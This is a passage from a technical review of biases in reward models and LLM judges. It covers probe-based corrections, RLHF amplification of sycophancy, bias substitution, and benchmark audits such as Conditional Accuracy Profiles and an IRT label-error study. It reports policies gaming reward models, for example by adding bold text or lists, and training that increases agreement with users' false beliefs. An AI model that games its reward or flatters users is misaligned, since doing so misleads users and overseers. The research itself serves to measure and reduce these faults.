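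C: 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14; B: 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06; A and D: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 each

Dividing by the total of 0.22 gives C a 64% chance. C is now the best choice, even though B ranked first without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues excluded questions that the reward model had ranked wrongly, because following the user could be reasonable on those questions. This example shows that following the user can also be reasonable on some of the questions they kept. A stricter test would keep only questions on which the right answer led by a wide margin.

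Matters of taste may have no right answer to defend. If a user asks for help planning a garden around roses, a response that accepts that choice is following instructions.

### Removing a bias with a linear correction

A scalar reward model computes its score from its internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in that state corresponding to the unwanted feature. For length, they averaged the states for long correct solutions, subtracted the average for short correct ones, and scaled the difference to a magnitude of 1. They called the result a probe. Most probes needed about 500 examples from each dataset.

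To correct the score of a new response, they removed the part of its state that lies along the probe:

corrected state = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the original state, p is the probe, and p · h measures how strongly the feature is present. If the score is a weighted sum of the state, with weights w, this is the same as adjusting the score directly:

corrected score = original score − (p · h)(w · p)

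Suppose p · h is 2.0 for a long answer and 0.5 for a short one, and w · p is 0.4. The correction subtracts 0.8 points from the long answer's score and 0.2 from the short one's, which removes a 0.6-point advantage for the long answer. If w · p were negative, as in a model that penalises length, the same formula would raise the long answer's score relative to the short one's.

| Reward model | Length difference, in points | Hedging penalty, in points |
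|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Ai2-Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 |

The correction nearly eliminated the hedging penalty in the newer models. It also made their preference for direct answers depend more on whether they had ranked the question correctly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama now preferred the direct version of the right answer for 65% of the questions it had ranked correctly, but only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly. Before the correction, both figures were close to 100%.

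Removing a whole direction can also remove useful information. For the confidence labels, the full correction raised Skywork-Qwen 8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered Skywork-Llama's from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of the component left Skywork-Llama's correlation at 0.35. Results for answer order also varied between models. On school mathematics, DeBERTa's standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while Skywork-Llama's stayed at about 7.7.

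The method failed for agreement with the user. With it, Ai2's model accepted 36% of wrong suggestions on MMLU, down from 50%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, it accepted only 37% of right suggestions, down from 83%. On school mathematics, it accepted 89% of wrong suggestions, up from 76%.

Agreeing with a correct suggestion and agreeing with a wrong one look much the same inside the model. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77 for agreement, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling long solutions from short ones. To separate the two kinds of agreement, the classifier would have to detect whether the user's answer was correct, which is much harder than detecting length.

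### Why RewardBench 2 scores hardly moved

With the length, order and hedging corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa had little room to fall because its score of about 26% was already close to guessing. The average for the other four models dropped from 81.1% to 80.1%. The paper's statistical test rules out a loss of five points or more, but a small real loss remains possible.

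The corrections therefore reduce general accuracy very little, which also means that RewardBench 2 can't be used to detect these biases in a reward model. Skywork-Llama's hedging penalty fell from 27 points to less than 1, while its RewardBench 2 accuracy went from 89.4% to 89.3%. (Its official score of 84.1% weights the six domains equally.) Across all five models, the hedging correction changed which response won in only 257 cases, so few of the benchmark's items seem to depend on whether a model penalises hedging.

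Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. For one Skywork model, the combined corrections reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.0. In RLHF, this is roughly like making the KL penalty four times as strong, so training with the corrected model would need new settings even though it ranks responses almost as before.

Removing a bias does not always help a reward model choose better answers. Fein and colleagues tested the length correction in best-of-N sampling, with 64 candidate solutions for each school mathematics problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

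### How a bias grows when a policy exploits it

*From Lists to Emojis* traces how a bias in a few training pairs reaches the answers of a finished chat model. It first tests existing preference models on pairs of responses that are identical except for one formatting feature. An unbiased model should choose each version about half the time. ArmoRM chose the version with bold text 98% of the time, but chose the versions with lists or emojis close to half the time.

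The researchers then removed all examples of the feature from the data and trained reward models on the rest. The resulting model chose responses with lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

In best-of-N sampling with a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 256 raised the share of chosen answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training a policy with repeated rounds of DPO using this reward model had a stronger effect, raising the share of its answers with bold text from 0.4% to 27% and the share with lists from 27% to 56%. The policy earned a higher score by adding bold text, which is easier than improving the content.

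Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when the same thing happens with agreement. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. If the starting policy agrees with a share p of the time, the optimal RLHF policy agrees with a share of

p × A / (p × A + (1 − p) × C)

where A is the average of exp(score / β) over agreeing responses and C is the same average over correcting ones. As before, β is the strength of the KL penalty. If agreeing responses all score 1, correcting ones all score 0 and β is 1, a policy that starts out agreeing 20% of the time ends up agreeing 40% of the time. One that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%, so a policy that already knows the truth has some protection.

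The exponential gives extra weight to very high scores, which an ordinary pair test can miss. Suppose correcting responses all score 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −1 and the other 10% score 4. The reward model would score the correction higher in 90% of pairs, and agreeing responses would have the lower average score. Even so, with β at 1, training would raise agreement from 20% to 59%, because the policy would learn to produce the rare agreeing responses that score 4.

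To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, the answer chosen by best-of-N sampling became more likely to agree with the user as N grew, while on the rest it became less likely to agree. The difference in average score therefore predicted in practice whether agreement would rise or fall, although the theory allows exceptions.

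Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the annotators. If annotators tend to prefer responses that agree with the user over ones that correct the user, the reward model learns the same preference. They suspect that the effect is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but they didn't test this.

They also derive the smallest change to RLHF that would stop agreement from rising by subtracting a penalty from agreeing responses whenever the user's belief is false. In the first example, the penalty would be 1 point, equal to agreement's advantage. Using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. The linear correction failed because it had no information about which beliefs were false. Shapira and colleagues haven't yet tested their version of the penalty in training.

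### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A correction can pass the test for the bias it targets and still make the trained policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork-Llama as the reward model and subtracted points for every token in the answer. The table compares training without a penalty to training with the strongest one, 0.08 points per token.

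| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the policy became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA's open-ended questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

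Skywork-Llama's bias against hedging probably explains the higher confidence. Hedges already lowered the reward, and because they make answers longer, the length penalty added to the incentive to drop them. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped the policy find the right fact.

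Length and agreement are also connected. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a personal dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A reward model that favours short answers could therefore favour flattering ones, although agreement didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

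*From Lists to Emojis* reports a similar side effect. Researchers had retrained the reward model FsfairX to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. The retrained version chose responses with lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test set can rule out this kind of failure, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test results stay the same, and only the starting policy varies. One policy improves, another improves but picks up a new bias, and two get worse. The fixed test can't distinguish these outcomes because training moves each policy towards responses that the test set doesn't represent.

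They recommend that developers use the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and then measure length, confidence and agreement in the resulting answers, along with correctness. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that they reviewed reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had worked without side effects. The 30 include Fein and colleagues' paper on linear correction, which has several of the same authors. In the new tests, that correction improved results for four of the five reward models and made them worse for one.

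### Rewrites that keep the meaning, and larger collections of biases

Controlled-change tests find only the biases their designers think to look for. *reWordBench* (2025) tests a wider range of changes by rewriting RewardBench items in many ways that should not affect which response is better. A robust reward model should pass the rewritten item whenever it passes the original, but all the leading RewardBench models it tested were brittle under small changes.

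Some of the rewrites target code, mathematics or safety items. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) says that specific artifacts in these items may bias reward models. The boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs are one example. A fall in accuracy after a rewrite can show that a model's original score depended partly on such artifacts. The evidence from paraphrases is weaker because language models wrote them and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand. A paraphrase that changed the meaning could make the official label wrong.

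*reWordBench* also trained reward models with an added loss term to make them more robust. These models gave more consistent scores, and LLM judges rated the outputs of models aligned using them as better.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. The paper reports each model's bias score next to its accuracy on the unaltered items, so readers can distinguish a biased model from a weak one. Skywork-Llama was right on 83% of the unaltered items but was still highly susceptible to several of the biases, as was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

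*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used JudgeBiasBench to test a correction that adapts to each dataset. The method learns separate directions for features such as length, formatting, confidence and agreement. Without using a new dataset's labels, it measures which of these features affect the scores most. It then changes only the weights of the final scoring layer. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models. The researchers built the Arena-StyleConflict set from human votes in which style and preference conflict.

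| Test | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard items | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |

The most useful correction varied by dataset and by reward model. On JudgeBiasBench, accuracy rose by 6.0 points when the method chose one correction for each dataset, but by only 1.0 point when it always applied the correction that had worked best on the original training data. On RM-Bench's hard items, the fixed correction did slightly better, with a gain of 6.6 points compared with 6.2.

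These gains may not mean that the corrected models judge content better, because a model can improve on RM-Bench's hard items by starting to favour plain answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet's retrained model lost about as much on the easy items as it gained on the hard ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues limited the loss of accuracy on their original preference data, but their main results omit RM-Bench's easy items, where a reversed bias would show up.

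Their training experiments provide better evidence. They trained each of two small language models with the original reward model and with the corrected one. The original increased the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers from 274 to 331 words, while the corrected version increased it only to 285. An LLM judge's ratings of flattery and agreement rose from 0.06 to 0.08 with the original and fell to 0.04 with the corrected version, which also led to higher quality ratings. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correction reduced length and agreement with almost no change in quality. These results cover two of the side effects that Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking, but not confidence, the one that rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

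## Conditional Accuracy Profiles: eight scores in place of one

An LLM judge can resist padding and flattery and still miss a factual error, or catch errors but change its verdict when the two answers swap places. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures these strengths and weaknesses separately by splitting a judge's accuracy on response pairs into eight scores. Four cover kinds of error, three cover changes in presentation, and one covers the reasons the judge gives.

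### The eight conditions

The table uses an invented question, "Does salt melt ice on roads?" The right answer is "Salt usually melts road ice because it lowers the freezing point of water, but it fails in extreme cold."

| Condition | What the test changes | The judge passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | the wrong answer adds an invented fact, such as a Roman law on salting roads | it picks the right answer |
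| Logical errors | the wrong answer says that salt raises the freezing point | it picks the right answer |
| Overclaims | the wrong answer says that salt always melts road ice | it picks the right answer |
| Omissions | the wrong answer leaves out the limit in extreme cold | it picks the right answer |
| Style | plain or polished wording | it is right both times |
| Length | the wrong answer at normal or double length | it is right both times |
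| Order | the right answer comes first or second | it is right both times |
| Stated reason | nothing; the test uses only right verdicts | its reason identifies the error |

Each score is the share of the relevant items that the judge passes. For a judge j and a condition c on a dataset D,

CAP_c(j; D) = average of I_c(x; j) over all items x in D_c

D_c is the set of items that test the condition, and I_c is 1 if the judge passes the item and 0 otherwise. For the four kinds of error, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the score is the average of the two verdicts.

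The robustness scores require both verdicts to be right, rather than merely to match, because a model can choose the same wrong answer twice. GPT-4o-mini chose the same answer in both orders on 80.9% of the pairs, but that answer was right on only 61.0% of the pairs and wrong on 19.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same answer in both orders on 96.9% of the pairs and was right both times on 95.3%.

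This "both correct" rule makes a robustness score partly a measure of accuracy. A judge that ignored order but was right on only 70% of pairs would score 70%, lower than a judge that scored 75% and changed its verdict on the remaining 25%. Li and colleagues therefore also report consistency, which shows whether a low score comes from changed verdicts or from mistakes that stay the same in both orders.

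### How the test works

To measure all eight conditions on the same items, Li and colleagues built JUDGEREVA-STANDARD from 2,092 questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. The right answers came from existing question sets, and GPT-4o expanded the short ones into a few sentences. It then wrote a wrong answer to each question by planting one error, with 523 errors of each kind. GPT-4o also rated how hard each error was to spot, and if the rating was below 4 out of 5, the researchers had it try again, up to three times.

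Each item comes in plain, polished and padded versions. The padded version lengthens only the wrong answer. The three versions make 6,276 pairs, and each judge sees every pair in both orders, giving 12,552 verdicts.

Most judges scored above 90% on most conditions, which left little room to compare them, so the paper adds two harder subsets. The first contains the 245 plain items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. The second contains 139 items that Gemini 2.5 Pro made harder by adding a small flaw to the right answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one. Gemini made these changes without reference to the judges' results.

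### What older benchmarks can measure

The next table shows which conditions five older benchmarks can test. JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers, one objectively right and one wrong, and JudgeBench-Pro is a harder version.

| Condition | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | RewardBench | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | approximately | approximately | approximately | approximately | no |
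| Logical errors | approximately | approximately | approximately | approximately | no |
| Overclaims | no | no | no | no | no |
| Omissions | no | no | no | no | no |
| Style | after rewriting | no | no | no | directly |
| Length | after rewriting | no | no | no | no |
| Order | directly | directly | directly | directly | directly |
| Stated reason | directly | directly | directly | directly | directly |

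"Approximately" means that an existing category of questions stands in for a kind of error. On JudgeBench, for example, accuracy on 154 knowledge questions serves as the factual score. Some of these substitutes are poor. For RewardBench, Li and colleagues use the Chat Hard section to measure factual errors, but most of its pairs come from LLMBar, which they mark in the same table as unable to measure them.

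Rewriting a pair of answers can make up for a missing style or length test only if the label is still right afterwards. In MT-Bench, people voted between two particular texts, usually from different models. Suppose they preferred a tidy answer to a rambling one that made the same points. If a tester polishes both answers, the reason for the vote disappears, but the first answer is still labeled as better, so a judge that picks the second is marked wrong without having made a mistake.

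Human votes correlate with surface features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's votes with a program that used only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Some of that agreement may be legitimate, because better answers can be longer. JudgeBench avoids the problem because a correct answer stays correct after a careful rewrite, and because the same model wrote both answers in each pair.

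### Results for seven judges

The table compares three of the eight scores, in percent, on the full set and on the 245 hard items.

| Judge | Factual: full | Factual: hard | Omissions: full | Omissions: hard | Order: full | Order: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 92.4 | 86 | 59.2 | 95.3 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 82.2 | 93 | 70.5 | 90.6 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 76.3 | 92 | 56.4 | 86.5 | 63.4 |
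| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 73.2 | 94 | 61.5 | 88.0 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 | 57.2 | 95 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 40.5 | 94 | 64.1 | 72.9 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 12.5 | 95 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 14.8 |

Sonnet had the best overall accuracy on the hard items, 89.7%, but only 59.2% on omissions. Haiku scored 70.5% on omissions, but it isn't clearly better, because the subset has just 39 omission items and the 95% intervals overlap (46–72% for Sonnet and 56–83% for Haiku). The hard subset also makes the weaker judges look worse than they are, because its items were chosen partly based on those judges' mistakes.

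The full set of 523 omission items gives firmer evidence. Sonnet scored 86% and the other six judges scored 92 to 95%, so Sonnet does have a particular weakness on this test. Judges that did well on factual errors tended to rank low on omissions. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. However, the six judges other than Sonnet scored so closely on omissions that chance could easily change their order.

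The results on the 139 items that Gemini made harder are similar but less clear. Llama and GPT-4o-mini ranked fifth and last overall but scored highest on omissions, at 56.7% and 51.7%. Those scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the other five judges scored 33 to 38%. The top two may have been guessing while the stronger judges preferred the wrong answer. That preference wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Gemini had put a flaw in the right answer and useful extra facts in the wrong one. This subset also has only 30 omission items.

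The eight scores give fewer than eight independent results. On the full set, the rankings for factual errors, length, order and stated reasons correlate with one another at 0.83 to 0.96, so they are mostly redundant. Omissions and style produce different rankings.

The score for stated reasons leaves out wrong verdicts, so readers need to consider it together with accuracy. On the hard items, GPT-4o-mini gave a good reason for 75% of its right verdicts, but it gave both a right verdict and a good reason only about 20% of the time. Sonnet's figures are 86% and 77%. The intervals are very wide, and the one for GPT-4o-mini's 75% runs from 25% to 100%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the reasons. It agreed with a human annotator on 110 of 120 and rejected the other ten, which the annotator had accepted.

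### Why order gives the most stable ranking

The judges' rankings on the order condition are the most consistent across the six benchmarks. The correlation between two benchmarks' rankings averages 0.87 and ranges from 0.71 to 1.00. One likely reason is that all six benchmarks measure order the same way but use different stand-ins for factual and logical errors. The "both correct" rule probably contributes too, because it rewards general accuracy as well as indifference to order.

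The same rule complicates the results on JudgeBench-Pro. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) created it in *BiasScope* by having a language model rewrite JudgeBench's wrong answers to exploit ten biases. They kept the 1,341 of 6,200 rewritten pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both answer orders, then removed 163 whose two answers were equivalent.

The seven judges' order scores averaged 30.7 points lower than on JudgeBench, a slightly larger drop than in the scores standing in for factual errors (28.4) and logical errors (25.1). Li and colleagues conclude that robustness to order is fragile, but the drop may mostly reflect lower accuracy. The filter selected pairs that misled a judge in both orders, and a judge that picks the wrong answer both times loses points on the order score even though order didn't change its choice.

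### How far the results generalise

The seven judges are all older models, and with so few, replacing one can change a correlation between rankings a lot. The use of machine-written errors also limits the results. When Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the wrong answers for 200 of the questions, every judge scored lower on every condition they compared, in one case by 40 points, although GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally hard to spot. The judges' rankings barely changed for factual errors, logical errors, overclaims and order, with correlations of 0.84 to 1.00. For omissions the correlation was only 0.25, though Sonnet still came last.

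The paper describes a manual check of only 431 items, those whose errors GPT-4o had rated too obvious. Planted omissions can go wrong without such checks. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. In most failures, the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the edited text no longer read naturally. The short answers in JUDGEREVA-STANDARD leave less room for repetition, but its rate of failed edits is unknown.

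Fox and colleagues also provide independent evidence that omissions are a separate weakness. Each of their eight judge designs read the transcript of a medical consultation and one version of the note. When a note contained added or altered facts, the judges scored it below its correct version 79 to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a note omitted facts, they did so 50 to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Fox works at Composo, a company that runs such judges commercially.

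Their explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to check. Asking "Is anything missing?" more insistently, or taking more votes, did not make detection usable. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one helped. The better of two methods based on this idea flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

The judges in JUDGEREVA-STANDARD had an easier task because they saw the complete answer beside the incomplete one. This probably explains much of the difference between 86–95% accuracy on its omissions and near-chance accuracy on the notes.

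### What a single score hides

Chen and colleagues argue for profiles using two numbers. The first is how often a judge's verdict stays the same after a harmless edit, such as a change of format, and the second is how often it changes after an edit that alters the meaning. Three human annotators decided which edits made a scientific claim go further than its evidence allowed. Seven judges averaged 94.5% on the first and 31.9% on the second. They detected 37.9% of removed conditions and only 21.0% of removed hedges.

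A judge that gives every text the same verdict scores 100% on edits that should leave the verdict unchanged and 0% on edits that should change it. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit scores 0% and 100%. Both average 50%, despite having opposite faults. The lower of the two scores is zero for both judges, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they argue that no single score can separate a valid judge from a broken one. But the lower score doesn't show which fault a judge has, and a developer needs to know that to fix it.

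Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in how often a bias reverses their correct verdicts. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Ai2's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of the unaltered pairs. Adding features meant to trigger a bias reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's. For length bias alone, the figures were 38.2% and 15.5%.

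Across all the biases tested, the Skywork model changed 288 right verdicts to wrong ones but also 243 wrong verdicts to right ones, so some of its reversals may come from the rewriting itself rather than from a consistent bias.

### MRMBench: looking inside the reward model

MRMBench tests for preferences in a reward model's internal state instead of its choices. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed labelled responses to a reward model and recorded its internal state for each one. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from those states, leaving the reward model unchanged. If the classifier succeeds on new responses, the reward model's state contains information about the quality that the labels describe.

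The benchmark covers six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The easy version has two classes for each, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. Of the 16 models in the main comparison, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest averages, at 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. No model ranked high on all six qualities.

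Many of the easy scores appear to come from always predicting the most common class, which makes them less impressive than they look. In the complexity training data, 87% of the responses are labelled "basic", and five models have the same complexity score, 90.9%. UltraRM-13B and the much smaller RM-Gemma-2B have the same six scores to within 0.1 points, although most of UltraRM's are listed under different qualities, probably because of a misprint. Both average 74.4%. If a classifier that ignores the response would get the same average, the leading model beats it by only about five points.

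Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each one to train a language model. MRMBench scores correlated at 0.89 with the language models' win rates, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. The ten reward models came from two base models and otherwise differed only in the amount of training data, so it is uncertain whether the advantage would hold for a more varied group.

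A classifier can find information that the reward model doesn't use. The reward model computes its score with its own weights, which may ignore verbosity even if the classifier detects it perfectly. MRMBench therefore shows what a reward model could take into account, but we need to test the model's choices to see what it rewards.

### Applying the profile to scalar reward models

Six of the eight conditions carry over to scalar reward models. A tester can score the right and wrong answers separately for each kind of error, then repeat the test with polished and padded versions. The "both correct" rule works as before.

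A scalar model scores each response alone, so its order score would equal its accuracy and the order condition adds nothing. The order of options inside a prompt can still matter, as Fein and colleagues found. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* leaves the order column blank for scalar models, along with the columns for two biases that depend on presenting both responses together. Scalar models also don't give reasons, and MRMBench only partly substitutes for stated reasons because it can't show why a particular answer received a higher score.

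Omissions may be harder for scalar models to detect than the JUDGEREVA-STANDARD results suggest. A scalar model scores an incomplete answer without the complete one for comparison, so its task is closer to that of the judges in the clinical study. Li and colleagues tested only LLM judges, so they did not measure how large this weakness is in scalar models.

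## An audit of 20,986 items from seven benchmarks: label errors and format-specific skill

When a reward model fails an item, the official answer may be wrong. In 2026, Land and Bikel searched seven benchmarks for mislabels by giving the same items to 114 models and looking for items where stronger models disagreed with the official answer more than weaker models did. Their pool mixes three item formats, so it also shows whether reward models are better at one format than another. Both work at the AI company Writer, and Land co-authored RewardBench 2, one of the audited benchmarks.

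| Item format | Benchmarks | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 13,225 |
| Preference set of four | RewardBench 2, without Ties | 1,385 |
| Four-way multiple choice | GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MATH-MC (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 6,376 |

RM-Bench supplies 10,324 of the items, almost half, because each of its prompts yields up to nine pairs.

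Six of the 114 models are reward models and the other 108 are language models, ranging from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems. The language models chose an answer and gave a reason, while the reward models scored each response or option.

### Item response theory

A plain percentage treats all test questions alike. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, uses the full record of who passed which question to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance that a test-taker of ability θ passes an item of difficulty b as

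P(pass) = σ(θ − b)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the test-taker competing against the item. When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page fits a version of this model to the verdicts of 19 systems. On verdicts left out of the fitting, the model gives a correct verdict a higher predicted chance of being correct than an incorrect one about 75% of the time.

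Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters for each item:

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

A "match" means that the model picks the official answer, whether or not that answer is right.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | ability | how strong the model is, on one scale for all items |
| b | difficulty | the ability at which the curve is halfway between floor and ceiling |
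| a | discrimination | how sharply the chance changes around that point |
| c | floor | the chance of a match for a very weak model |
| d | ceiling | the chance of a match for a very strong model |

The floor is usually near the guessing rate. The ceiling was originally meant to account for able students who sometimes make careless mistakes, but it can also reveal a wrong answer key. Suppose an item has discrimination 2, difficulty 0 and floor 0.25. The table shows the chance of a match with a ceiling of 1 and with a ceiling of 0.

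| Ability | Ceiling 1 | Ceiling 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

When the ceiling is 1, stronger models match the official answer more often, as they should on a hard but sound item. When it is 0, they match it less often, which suggests that they have found a better answer. Weak models do about equally badly in both cases, so their answers barely help distinguish hard items from mislabeled ones.

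The zero point of the ability scale is a convention, as it is for reward scores. Land and Bikel set the average ability close to 0 and the standard deviation close to 1.

### How the test flags an item

Wrong labels could distort the ability estimates, since a model that agreed with them would look stronger. Land and Bikel therefore estimated ability first, using 16,300 items on which models that did well on the rest of the subset also tended to do well. For this step they fixed the ceiling at 1 and the floor at the guessing rate. They then held the abilities constant and fitted each item separately.

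Looking for items with a low fitted ceiling would have been an unreliable way to find label errors. The ceiling was almost exactly 1 for 12,357 items and almost exactly 0 for 151, so it hardly ranks the items within either group. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution. One mislabelled RewardBench 2 item received a ceiling of 0.73, although a falling curve described the responses better.

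Their test instead fits every item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 0 and once with it forced to 1, and compares the results:

Δℓ = ℓ(ceiling 0) − ℓ(ceiling 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that the fitted curve gives to the models' actual results. A positive Δℓ flags the item as suspect.

The curves in the table above show how this works with two models. Suppose the weak one, at −1.5, matches the official answer and the strong one, at 1.5, doesn't. The rising curve gives these results probabilities of 0.29 and 0.04, and the falling curve gives them 0.24 and 0.99. The average log probabilities are −2.29 for the rising curve and −0.72 for the falling curve, so Δℓ is +1.57. If only the strong model matches, Δℓ is −2.17.

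Real values of Δℓ are much smaller, because the procedure also adjusts the discrimination, difficulty and floor to suit each ceiling. But Δℓ is an average over 114 models, so a value of 0.1 means that the falling curve makes the full set of results e^11.4, or about 90,000, times as probable as the rising curve does. This ratio overstates the strength of the evidence, since related models tend to make the same mistakes.

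Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every language model gave the same answer, because such items can't show how agreement changes with ability. Most were easy items that all the language models passed, but on 27 every language model rejected the official answer. The researchers inspected these 27 by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste. They also removed 137 items on which the language models had no clear favourite, which left 19,164.

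### How often a flagged label is wrong

To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 judge each official answer. It read the item along with arguments from up to three strong models on each side, then classed the label as correct, wrong or "subjective", meaning both answers were acceptable. They assumed that the labels in GPQA Diamond, which experts wrote and checked, were all correct. They also reviewed more than 500 items by hand, covering every item outside GPQA with a Δℓ above 0.05.

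The test flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of them as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Precision was highest among the top-ranked items. Excluding subjective items, 98% of the top 100 and 95% of the top 200 were mislabeled.

If GPT-5.4's verdicts are right, 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items are faulty. That is roughly 550 items, compared with about 700 faulty items among those flagged, so removing every flagged item would leave around four in ten of the faulty items in place.

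Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models reject the official answer is much simpler and works nearly as well. Of the top 200 items in that ranking, 91.5% are mislabeled, compared with 73.5% when all the models count equally. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the strongest models, and the forced ceilings add a few percentage points.

### Where the flagged items are

| Subset | Items fitted | Flagged | Share |
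|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | 349 | 112 | 32% |
| RM-Bench, easy chat | 292 | 43 | 15% |
| RM-Bench, normal chat | 326 | 44 | 13% |
| RM-Bench, hard code | 576 | 69 | 12% |
| RM-Bench, hard math | 1,385 | 35 | 3% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 112 | 23 | 21% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 380 | 37 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 406 | 42 | 10% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 196 | 26 | 13% |
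| RewardBench, Reasoning | 1,120 | 4 | under 1% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 97 | 14 | 14% |
| GSM8K-MC, school mathematics | 1,296 | 5 | under 1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 6 | 4% |

RM-Bench accounts for 596 of the 874 flagged items, but the number of separate mistakes is smaller, because an error in one original answer reappears in every pair that uses a restyled version of it.

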